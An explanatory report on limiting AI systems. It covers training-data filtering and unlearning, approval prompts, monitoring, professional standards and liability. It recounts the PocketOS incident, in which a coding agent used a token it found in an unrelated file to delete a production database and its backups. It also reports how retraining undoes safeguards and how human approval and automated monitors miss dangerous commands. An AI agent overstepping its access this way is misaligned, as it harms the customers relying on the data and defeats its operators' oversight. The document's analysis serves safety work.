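Developers can remove dangerous material from the training text before training begins, because a model that has never read how to make a virus more infectious will have trouble explaining it. Filtering the text is difficult mainly because it runs to hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to do the sorting, and because a paper on viruses may be as useful to a vaccine researcher as to a terrorist.

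O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To avoid handling truly dangerous information, they targeted a stand-in, biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their full filter had two stages:

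1. A program searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of them.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

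The researchers also had to fix the test. On the standard set of multiple-choice questions about this kind of biology, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so a model can do well while knowing very little. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

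O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filter by training the models on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. The need for suitable text might, because the stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, which a lone amateur probably couldn't afford, though a government laboratory could.

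The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and they answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. This matters for agents, which can often search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little danger in such cases. That seems right for a fact anyone can look up, but less so for technical papers that an amateur couldn't follow without help. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could also make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for vetted laboratories only.

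Filtering also seems to work poorly against bad conduct, as opposed to dangerous knowledge. Other researchers had found that models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how precise the unwanted content is. A laboratory method appears in relatively few documents and a model can't guess it, but a model can put together an insult from ordinary words. If they are right, a filter could keep a model from knowing how to culture a pathogen, but would do little to stop an agent from deleting files it should have left alone.

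### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering requires a developer to know before training what the model shouldn't learn. A developer who finds out later can try "unlearning", which means training the finished model further so that it loses its knowledge of a subject. One common method scrambles the model's internal processing of that subject and is meant to leave the rest intact.

The knowledge tends to come back quickly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a model treated this way returned to the level of an unfiltered model within 50 steps of further training, on about 13 million tokens of the unwanted material. A model trained on strictly filtered data took 350 steps and 92 million tokens.

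In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared several methods on models they trained from scratch, with medicine as the unwanted subject. They also tried suppressing the subject during training by following every 50 ordinary steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives their results for a model with about 1 billion parameters. The second column shows how much medical text it took to restore the model to an unfiltered model's level at predicting such text. The other columns show the damage to the model's answers in subjects it was supposed to keep, measured as "loss", which rises as a model gives the correct answer a lower probability.

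| Method | Medical text needed to undo it, in tokens | Added loss on biology questions | Added loss on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Removing individual words and phrases | 0.23 million | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 0.59 | 0.16 |

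Unlearning made the filtered model only about 1.5 times as hard to retrain and more than doubled the damage to its performance in biology. Suppression made it about 20 times as hard to retrain and did much less damage. All four methods made the model worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. A finding of "no loss of unrelated abilities" can therefore be accurate but omit the effect on people who work in closely related subjects, who are the most likely to notice the limit. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) favours removing individual tokens but calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it removes text related to a subject instead of only the text that makes a model dangerous.

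The results in the second column are less encouraging. The model had trained on about 20 billion tokens, and an attacker could undo even the best of these methods with about 0.01% as much text. O'Brien and colleagues' filter withstood far more, 300 million tokens, but the two studies differ. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and a much broader subject, and they ended the attack once a model could predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered one. A model may pick up the style of medical papers well before it learns much medicine. Consistent with this, their suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one at answering medical questions when the attack ended. No single number describes how long a filter lasts, and *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even complete filtering can't guarantee that a model will be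 slow to relearn.

Developers will still need unlearning, which removes concepts from a model after training. *Pristine Models* (2026), a study of image generators, found that more aggressive unlearning does more damage to useful knowledge, because the model has stored that knowledge together with the unwanted concepts. It recommends keeping concepts that developers already know are off limits out of training, and using unlearning only for restrictions that arise later.

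How much the fragility matters depends on who can retrain the model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, customers can retrain the model only as far as the company allows. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain copies, and the company can't recall them. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights therefore has more reason to filter the training data from the start.

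### Freezing a model or letting it learn in use

A developer can also limit learning by freezing a model's weights at release. Otherwise, if a full evaluation takes two weeks and the system changes its weights every night, customers will always be using a version that nobody has evaluated.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to weapons. Safeguards added after the original training quickly stopped working, though no one had attacked them. The filtered models gained no knowledge of dangerous biology from the articles. This was one extra round of training in a laboratory, and a system that learns from its customers every day might change more or less. Still, the result suggests that developers should repeat safety tests after every update, even one that seems unrelated to safety. The experiments in which models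 trained on insecure code became nasty in general conversation also support this.

A frozen model goes out of date and repeats the same mistakes until its developer releases a new version. Developers usually compensate by letting the model search for recent information or keep notes. This helps, but it weakens the limit, because a model with fixed weights can still act on whatever it reads. The filtered models that answered questions from a passage they were given, for example, also had frozen weights. Freezing fixes only what a model has learned, so the developer still has to decide what it can look up.

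### PocketOS and the limits on access

PocketOS, a small American company, makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, the live data its customers relied on. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when a password or key failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

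To do this, the agent needed a token, a digital key that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had made the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

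PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted some of them and said that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken every principle it was given. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but nobody disputes what the agent did. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume.

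One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The agent had deleted the volume by a different route, but any sensible employee would have seen that the rule was meant to prevent this sort of action. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". They work only if the agent interprets them correctly and follows them, whereas a token without permission to delete would have stopped the agent regardless.

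Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a more limited token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave complete control. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens for a single project, which customers could narrow to one environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make this option obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the job needed. By Railway's account, the limit existed and would probably have worked, but the customer never found it. A developer who wants people to use a narrow setting should make it the default.

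Some people on social media blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That is a fair description, but in practice an agent has access to everything it can find. A deployer that lists only the tools it meant to provide will miss the old passwords left in its files.

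Railway later recovered the data. It also changed its system so that deletions requested by programs take effect after 48 hours, as deletions from its website already did. The delay would help against a careless employee or a thief as well as an AI agent, and it doesn't require anyone to predict why a deletion will happen. Railway has to store the data for two extra days, and the delay very occasionally annoys a customer who wants the data deleted immediately.

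Limits on access take more work to maintain when an agent needs many tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and the isolation breaks whenever a task needs the network or the rest of the computer. An agent that only reformats documents can work inside a sandbox without trouble. A programmer whose agent installs software and tests it online may spend a lot of time making exceptions to the sandbox, and each exception makes it less useful as a limit. Sandboxes can also fail, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face incident.

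### What users do with approval prompts

The usual way to limit an agent's autonomy is to make it ask the user before it acts, which works only if users read the requests. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a user who is asked this way is an approver or has a more involved role.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users review individual actions less as they gain experience. Among people who had used Claude Code about 750 times, more than 40% of sessions ran with no manual approval, about twice the share for new users. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of vigilance. The most common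 reason for them was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and some people interrupted because they thought Claude was too slow.

The same study found some human involvement in 87% of the simplest actions that Anthropic's business customers had agents carry out, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The figures cover only one company's models and rely on Claude's classifications, so the exact percentages call for some caution.

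Human approval loses its value when reviewers stop reading the requests. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who takes 20 seconds on each request spends more than an hour a day and finds a dangerous one about once a week. After a few hundred harmless requests, it's natural to start clicking "approve" without reading, and a reviewer who does this will approve the dangerous request too.

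Anthropic measured this effect in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Partway through each tester's coding session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which another model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

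In this experiment, adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, because the testers caught only six that the check had missed.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and a programmer guarding a live database would probably read more carefully. But evidence from real use also suggests that people skim. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of sessions start with the requests turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request didn't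 show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

Product designers could easily mistake repeated approvals for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish their work. Designers who responded by requesting approval less often would be treating that fatigue as consent to fewer checks.

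### Asking less often, about more important things

One alternative is to let users write their own rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that this protected people less well than the other two designs in the study, although only one of the differences was statistically reliable. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 told the agent to ask them at the time, so they still had to decide case by case. Agents took 148 actions that exceeded their task, and users had approved 133 of them. Stricter rules would sometimes have worked well. A rule never to share private data, for example, would have blocked all unwanted sharing without blocking anything the task needed.

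Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions looks more promising. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Many of those rejections were probably about taste or technique rather than danger, but they show that people read plans. A plan also describes the work in terms a person can judge, which a line of code often doesn't.

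A developer could also have the agent request approval only for actions that nobody can reverse. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. An agent that would otherwise ask for approval 1,000 times would then ask about eight times, few enough for a person to consider each request properly. The developer would need a reliable way to recognise such actions, which isn't always easy. The agent at PocketOS said it had guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment. Whoever runs the underlying service usually knows better than the agent which commands are permanent, so it makes sense for the service to require confirmation.

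Automated checks make mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, Anthropic's check missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, and the agent typically had to make one more attempt after each block. Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment if the reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

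### What the limits cost

The best public figure for how much computing power monitoring takes comes from OpenAI, which estimated in August 2026 that its new system uses roughly 20% as much as the work it monitors. The system runs a lightweight detector on every token the model produces and passes anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI says the percentage varies a great deal between kinds of work. At this rate, a company that spent $1 million on computing power for its agents would pay about $200,000 more to monitor them. If a serious accident would cost the company $10 million, monitoring would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of an accident by two percentage points. The case for monitoring is stronger when harm to other people is included, since the company might never have to pay for most of that harm.

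Isolating OpenAI's research systems was also expensive, partly because the company had to move experiments that had already started, but it gave no comparable figure. A developer that had built in the isolation from the beginning might have spent much less.

Requiring human approval mainly slows work down. According to Anthropic, business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) than those who don't. But the people who chose the automated check may already have been more productive, and the number of changes is a poor measure of their quality. The 25% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how much step-by-step approval slows a programmer, and may well be too high.

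Information Age cites a survey by the security company Rubrik in which roughly 86% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders said that overseeing agents manually took more work than the agents saved. Rubrik sells security for AI, and the survey collected opinions instead of measuring hours. But if the respondents are even partly right, many companies are paying for human oversight that, on Anthropic's evidence, catches few dangerous commands.

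The burden a limit imposes is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it gives. Filtering took less than 1% of O'Brien and colleagues' computing power and held up longer than every safeguard they added later. PocketOS would have needed only a few minutes to set up an access token with narrower permissions, and Railway's 48-hour delay imposes very little burden. A developer or deployer would struggle to justify leaving out precautions like these when an agent can reach other people's data. Continuous monitoring with a 20% overhead is easier to justify for a model that can break into computer systems than for one that sorts photographs, especially if the photographs are backed up where the model can't reach them.

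## What professional codes and standards ask of developers

Professional bodies asked developers to take special care with learning systems well before the accidents of 2026. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, adopted its current code of ethics in June 2018. Keith Miller and Marty Wolf, who helped lead the drafting, had argued a year earlier that Microsoft should have expected trouble from Tay.

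### A rule for unpredictable systems

Principle 2.5 of ACM's code (2018) calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If developers can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must carry out "frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use" or not deploy it. They must also tell the appropriate people about anything that might create a major risk. According to Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, attention to unintended consequences is one of the main differences from the previous code, from 1992.

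The ACM rule restricts only the release of systems, so a developer could train an extremely capable system, study it in a closed laboratory and still comply. "Future risks" is best read as kinds of harm, because ACM accepts elsewhere in the code that nobody is likely to anticipate every condition in which a system will operate.

Suppose a housing association wants an agent to handle tenants' repair requests. The agent reads each message, decides how urgent it is and books a plumber or electrician. It also learns from past bookings which complaints turned out to be trivial. Its developer can expect it to rank some emergencies too low, but can't predict which ones. A tenant who writes that the kitchen "smells funny" may have a gas leak, but if the agent has learned that most vague complaints are trivial, it may put the message at the bottom of the queue.

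To follow principle 2.5, the developer would test the agent on vaguely worded emergencies before releasing it. Staff would then reread a sample of the messages it had ranked as minor, perhaps daily for the first month and weekly after that. The developer would repeat the tests whenever the model or its tools changed, and before winter, when a broken boiler becomes more dangerous. If nobody will pay for this work, the developer shouldn't release the agent.

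The developer could also change the agent so that its risks are easier to predict. It could stop the agent from learning after release, or let it move requests up the queue but never down, so that most of its mistakes would be unnecessary visits. Principle 2.5 doesn't explicitly require such limits, but they reduce how much reassessment a developer has to do, so developers who take the principle seriously have a reason to adopt them.

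The wording of the ACM code leaves plenty of room for a developer who doesn't take it seriously. ACM doesn't define "frequent" or "reliably", or specify how bad the results must be before a developer has to withdraw a system. Under Principle 2.9, when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option "may be to not implement the system". Almost every useful system has some predictable misuse, so the word "may" leaves the decision to the developer. ACM intends this, since it describes the code as a basis for judgment and not "an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

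The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is more general. IEEE members agree to put public safety first, promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public, and be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates". A member who advertised that the repairs agent never misses an emergency would break the last commitment. The code has no equivalent of ACM's rule on unpredictable risks. An IEEE paper on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems (2023) quotes the same general commitments. Neither code mentions agents, but ACM's gives computing professionals a duty to see that standards of care are developed where none exist, and engineers have since written some.

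### Designing a system to fail safely

A fail-safe mechanism puts a system into a harmless state when something goes wrong. For example, a gas boiler closes its valve if the flame goes out. The standard IEEE 7009-2024, begun in 2017, applies this idea to autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE (2024) describes it as a practical baseline of methods and tools for building fail-safe mechanisms, meant for users and regulators as well as developers. Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* and notes that anyone can read it for free.

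For the repairs agent, fail-safe design would mean deciding in advance what counts as a failure, how the software will detect it and what happens next. The developer would keep a record of these decisions and of tests showing that the mechanism works. Forwarding every new message to on-call staff would be safer than just switching the agent off, which might leave a message about a gas leak on Friday night unread until Monday. This requires the housing association to have someone on call, so the developer alone can't make the system fail safely.

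The project's original plan seems to have been more ambitious. StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* lists procedures for certifying how safely a system fails "on a scale from weak to strong". IEEE's summary of the published standard doesn't mention such a scale, so a product built to the standard may not come with a grade. In November 2024 IEEE authorised work on a companion standard, 7009.1, about how to intervene when a system behaves abnormally. In June 2026 *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still listed it as forthcoming.

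### Keeping a system controllable

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published TS 8200, a technical specification on controlling AI systems, in April 2024. The text reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines a system as controllable if it shows its current state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. The controller may be a person or another external agent, so a controllable system doesn't necessarily have a human in charge.

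The specification defines safety separately from success. A safe state neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Loan software that wrongly turns down a good applicant has failed at its job but may still be in a safe state. Conversely, the repairs agent might follow its instructions by booking a plumber and still be unsafe because the tenant needed the gas emergency service. Any state whose safety is uncertain counts as unsafe. A system is "out of control" if it is in an unsafe state and can no longer receive or carry out workable instructions, for example because a connection has failed.

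The table applies some of the specification's main ideas to the repairs agent.

| Idea | What the developer would build | What the developer would document |
|---|---|---|
| Observable states | A screen showing whether the agent is ranking, booking or waiting | What each state means and how to recognise it |
| Control points, where a controller can intervene | A pause button and a switch that sends all messages to staff | Who may use each one |
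| A target state | A mode in which staff handle every request | Tests showing that the agent reaches this mode |
| Transfer of control | A handover that lists open cases and asks the staff member to confirm | How long the handover takes and what can go wrong |
| Side effects | A way to cancel bookings the agent has already made | Effects that nobody can reverse, such as a visit that has already taken place |

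The specification also covers the speed and cost of control. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a pause button that took a minute to work would have been useless. Developers therefore need to test how quickly each control takes effect, as well as whether it works. The specification includes sample documents for recording test results and extra requirements for systems that keep learning.

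The hardest step is listing the system's possible states. The specification acknowledges that nobody can determine all of a deep learning model's outputs in advance, so the developer may always have missed some states. A sensible response is to monitor for unfamiliar behaviour in general and hand control to a person when it appears, which fits the rule that uncertain states are unsafe. But an agent that handed over at the slightest doubt would forward nearly every message and save the staff no work, so the developer still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

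### Singapore's framework and NIST's work on agents

Singapore has gone further by telling organisations to set limits on an agent before they deploy it. The government launched its framework for agents on January 22, 2026. Its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. The revision added case studies and advice on agents from outside suppliers and on groups of agents that work together (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

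IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is close to what earlier sections called access. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people are involved. Drawing on work by Feng and colleagues, IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, ranging from a person approving every action to a person checking the records afterwards.

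While planning the repairs agent, the housing association could limit the agent's access by letting it read repair histories but not rent arrears, and book contractors but not pay them. It could limit the agent's autonomy by making it follow a fixed procedure whenever a message mentions gas, water or electricity. These limits would be harder to set if the agent worked by operating an ordinary computer and web browser. IMDA warns that such an agent can do anything a person could do there, so a short list of approved tools would reveal little about its access.

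IMDA thinks people can't continuously supervise every task once an organisation uses many agents. It recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and checking regularly that reviewers still consider what they approve. The May revision suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, which could reveal the kind of careless approval that Anthropic found in its experiment.

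The revision also explains how to choose between controls built into a system's structure or rules and controls that exist only in its prompt. PocketOS had relied on prompt controls, the weaker kind, when it gave its agent written safety rules. Since organisations can't foresee every risk, IMDA also wants them to introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them, much as ACM does. But the framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and most of these have little say in how capable the underlying model is, so it is mainly a guide to limiting access and autonomy, not intelligence.

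In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage when it asked for comments in spring 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the three priorities of its AI Agent Standards Initiative are industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. Pillsbury, a law firm, listed March and April deadlines for taking part, and NIST planned to publish research and guidance later. Better ways to identify agents would help the housing association find out which agent made a booking and on whose authority, but wouldn't settle whether the agent should have been allowed to make it.

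### How binding the codes and standards are

None of these documents can force a developer to comply on its own. Conventus Law notes that Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Following IEEE 7009 or TS 8200 is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The housing association could, for instance, write the handover tests into its purchase contract and refuse to pay if the agent fails them. Courts may also use standards as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

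ACM treats violations of its code as inconsistent with membership and may take action when a member reports one. But programmers don't have to be members to work, so someone expelled for releasing a dangerous agent could keep the same job.

Civil engineers and doctors have more to lose than software developers. In the United States, state boards license both professions, and many construction projects can't go ahead until a licensed engineer has sealed the plans. An engineer who approves a dangerous bridge can lose the right to approve future projects, and a doctor who loses a licence can't lawfully treat patients. Developers need no licence to write and sell most kinds of software. ACM hoped its code would put computing workers on a par with doctors, lawyers, educators, clergy and journalists, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018).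 Journalists are probably the closest comparison, because they too have codes of ethics but in many countries need no licence.

Licensing also gives professionals some power to refuse. If an engineer won't seal the plans for an unsafe bridge, the builder has to find another licensed engineer willing to risk their career. Programmers usually don't need a license, so if one refuses to remove the repairs agent's gas procedure, a manager can give the job to someone else the same day.

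There are good reasons to hesitate before licensing everyone who works on AI. A licensing exam needs a settled body of knowledge, and researchers still disagree about how to make a capable agent safe. Licensing would also shut out students and hobbyists who do no harm. It might be more practical to require one qualified person to approve the release of any system that could seriously hurt people. That person would need the authority to delay the release and protection from being fired for doing so.

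### What an individual programmer can do

Most programmers therefore have to rely on their own judgment and whatever influence they have at work. Suppose the housing association's developer tells a programmer to remove the gas procedure because it sends too many false alarms to staff.

The programmer can begin by objecting. The ACM advises professionals to consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and the same approach makes sense for a bad instruction. A short message with test results, such as "without this step the agent missed 4 of 50 gas leaks", takes little time and may be enough. It also creates a record, so nobody can later claim the danger was unforeseeable. The manager may know something the programmer doesn't, perhaps that a separate detector already covers every flat.

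If the manager insists, the programmer can refuse. Under principle 2.6, a professional's ethical judgment should be the "final guide" in deciding whether to accept an assignment. Refusing may not save the procedure, but someone else must then make the decision knowing that a colleague thought it dangerous. Refusing is harder for a new employee whose visa depends on the job than for a senior engineer with several other offers.

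Reporting a danger is risky for developers. ACM says professionals are obliged to report signs of risk, and if leaders don't act, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". It also warns that careless reports can do harm. Its confidentiality rule makes an exception for evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or ACM's code, but even then professionals should disclose the information only to appropriate authorities. But the employer never agreed to this exception and may treat the disclosure as a breach of contract. Some laws protect whistleblowers, but only in specified circumstances.

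The programmer can also resign, which ends their part in the work and may be the only honest course if the whole product is dangerous. But the company then loses someone who understood the problem, and the programmer can no longer see whether the company fixed it. For a single bad decision, it is usually better to object and refuse first.

How much a person ought to do depends on how bad the harm could be, how much they know and how much they can change. A programmer who discovers that the gas procedure is missing should do more than one who only designs the icons. The person who ordered its removal is more responsible than either. The ACM likewise gives leaders a greater responsibility to uphold its code.

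### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such a conflict. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that the company had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement to the newspaper, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" and said its investigation had found that they went outside established procedures.

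The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disputed this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

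OpenAI answered on October 9 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust, but gave no further details of what they had done.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. An outsider would need to see the messages, the policy in force at the time, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who broke it to decide between the accounts. The researchers' explanation would be much more likely if OpenAI had only warned an engineer who sent similar material to a supplier, while OpenAI's would be much more likely if the messages contained secrets that METR didn't need.

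The dismissals may affect other employees whichever side is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the firings, inside and outside the company, had already discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Dent (2026) also reports this fear in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Employees who aren't sure which conversations with an outside assessor are allowed will probably say less, even about a danger the assessor was hired to find. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by giving staff written rules about what they may share with each assessor and having someone outside the management chain review any dismissal that results from such a conversation.

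## How liability law treats unpredictable behaviour

Developers rarely lose money for breaking a professional code, but they can if they lose a lawsuit. Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, but a developer who expects to pay for damage has a reason to limit a system beforehand. That reason is stronger when victims have less to prove and when courts reject the defence that nobody could have predicted the harm.

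### What a careful developer would spend

In most accident cases the victim has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. According to *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the victim must show that the defendant had a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Defendants breach the duty when their conduct creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. Usually they need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, such as a customer slipping on a restaurant's wet floor.

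Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what it would cost to reduce. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, the comparison is with the part of the loss it would prevent.

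Suppose a developer runs an agent that controls the heating and plumbing in office buildings. The agent does a million tasks a year, and in one of every 100,000 it leaves a valve open and floods a neighbouring business, causing $50,000 of damage. The expected loss each year is

1,000,000 × (1/100,000) × $50,000 = $500,000

An approval step, in which a caretaker confirms certain commands, would cost the developer $100,000 a year and save other people $250,000 by halving the loss, so leaving it out looks careless. Nobody can predict which business will flood next, but the developer knows to expect about ten floods a year.

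| Yearly cost of the approval step | Damage it prevents | Net benefit | Leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 | Looks careless |
| $240,000 | $250,000 | $10,000 | Is a close call |
| $400,000 | $250,000 | −$150,000 | Looks reasonable |

If the step cost $400,000, the developer could probably leave it out without being negligent. Ten floods a year would still happen, and the neighbours or their insurers would pay for the damage.

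The answer also depends on the alternatives. Asking the caretaker only about main valves might cost $20,000 and prevent $200,000 of damage. Moving from that to the full approval step would then cost another $80,000 but prevent only another $50,000 of damage, so a careful developer could stop at the cheaper version.

These figures assume that caretakers read the requests. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the full step would prevent $68,000 of damage, less than its $100,000 cost. A court that accepted any human approval as reasonable care would encourage developers to pay for a precaution that prevents little damage.

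Real developers rarely know the failure rate this well. Even after a test of 10,000 tasks with no failures, the true rate could be 30 times higher, causing $15 million of damage a year. That is a reason to test further, or to start with a few buildings, before relying on the lower estimate.

Judges ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done, and juries usually answer without working through a formula. They may be harsh on a company that calculated the price of an injury and decided to accept it. The type of loss also matters. A flood damages property, but in many American states someone who has lost only money, and has no contract with the defendant, usually can't recover it through a negligence claim. The car rental businesses that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database might therefore have had to rely on their contracts, and software contracts often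 cap what the supplier must pay.

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that has allegedly harmed somebody may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people (text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316*, 2025).

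If a flooded neighbour sued the developer of the plumbing agent, AB 316 would prevent the developer from escaping liability by saying that the agent had opened the valve on its own initiative. The developer could still argue that a burst pipe had caused the flood, that no careful developer would have expected the agent to touch that valve, or that the building's manager had switched off the approval step. AB 316 therefore doesn't close the responsibility gap completely, because a developer can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the kind of harm, which was always a stronger defence than the machine's autonomy.

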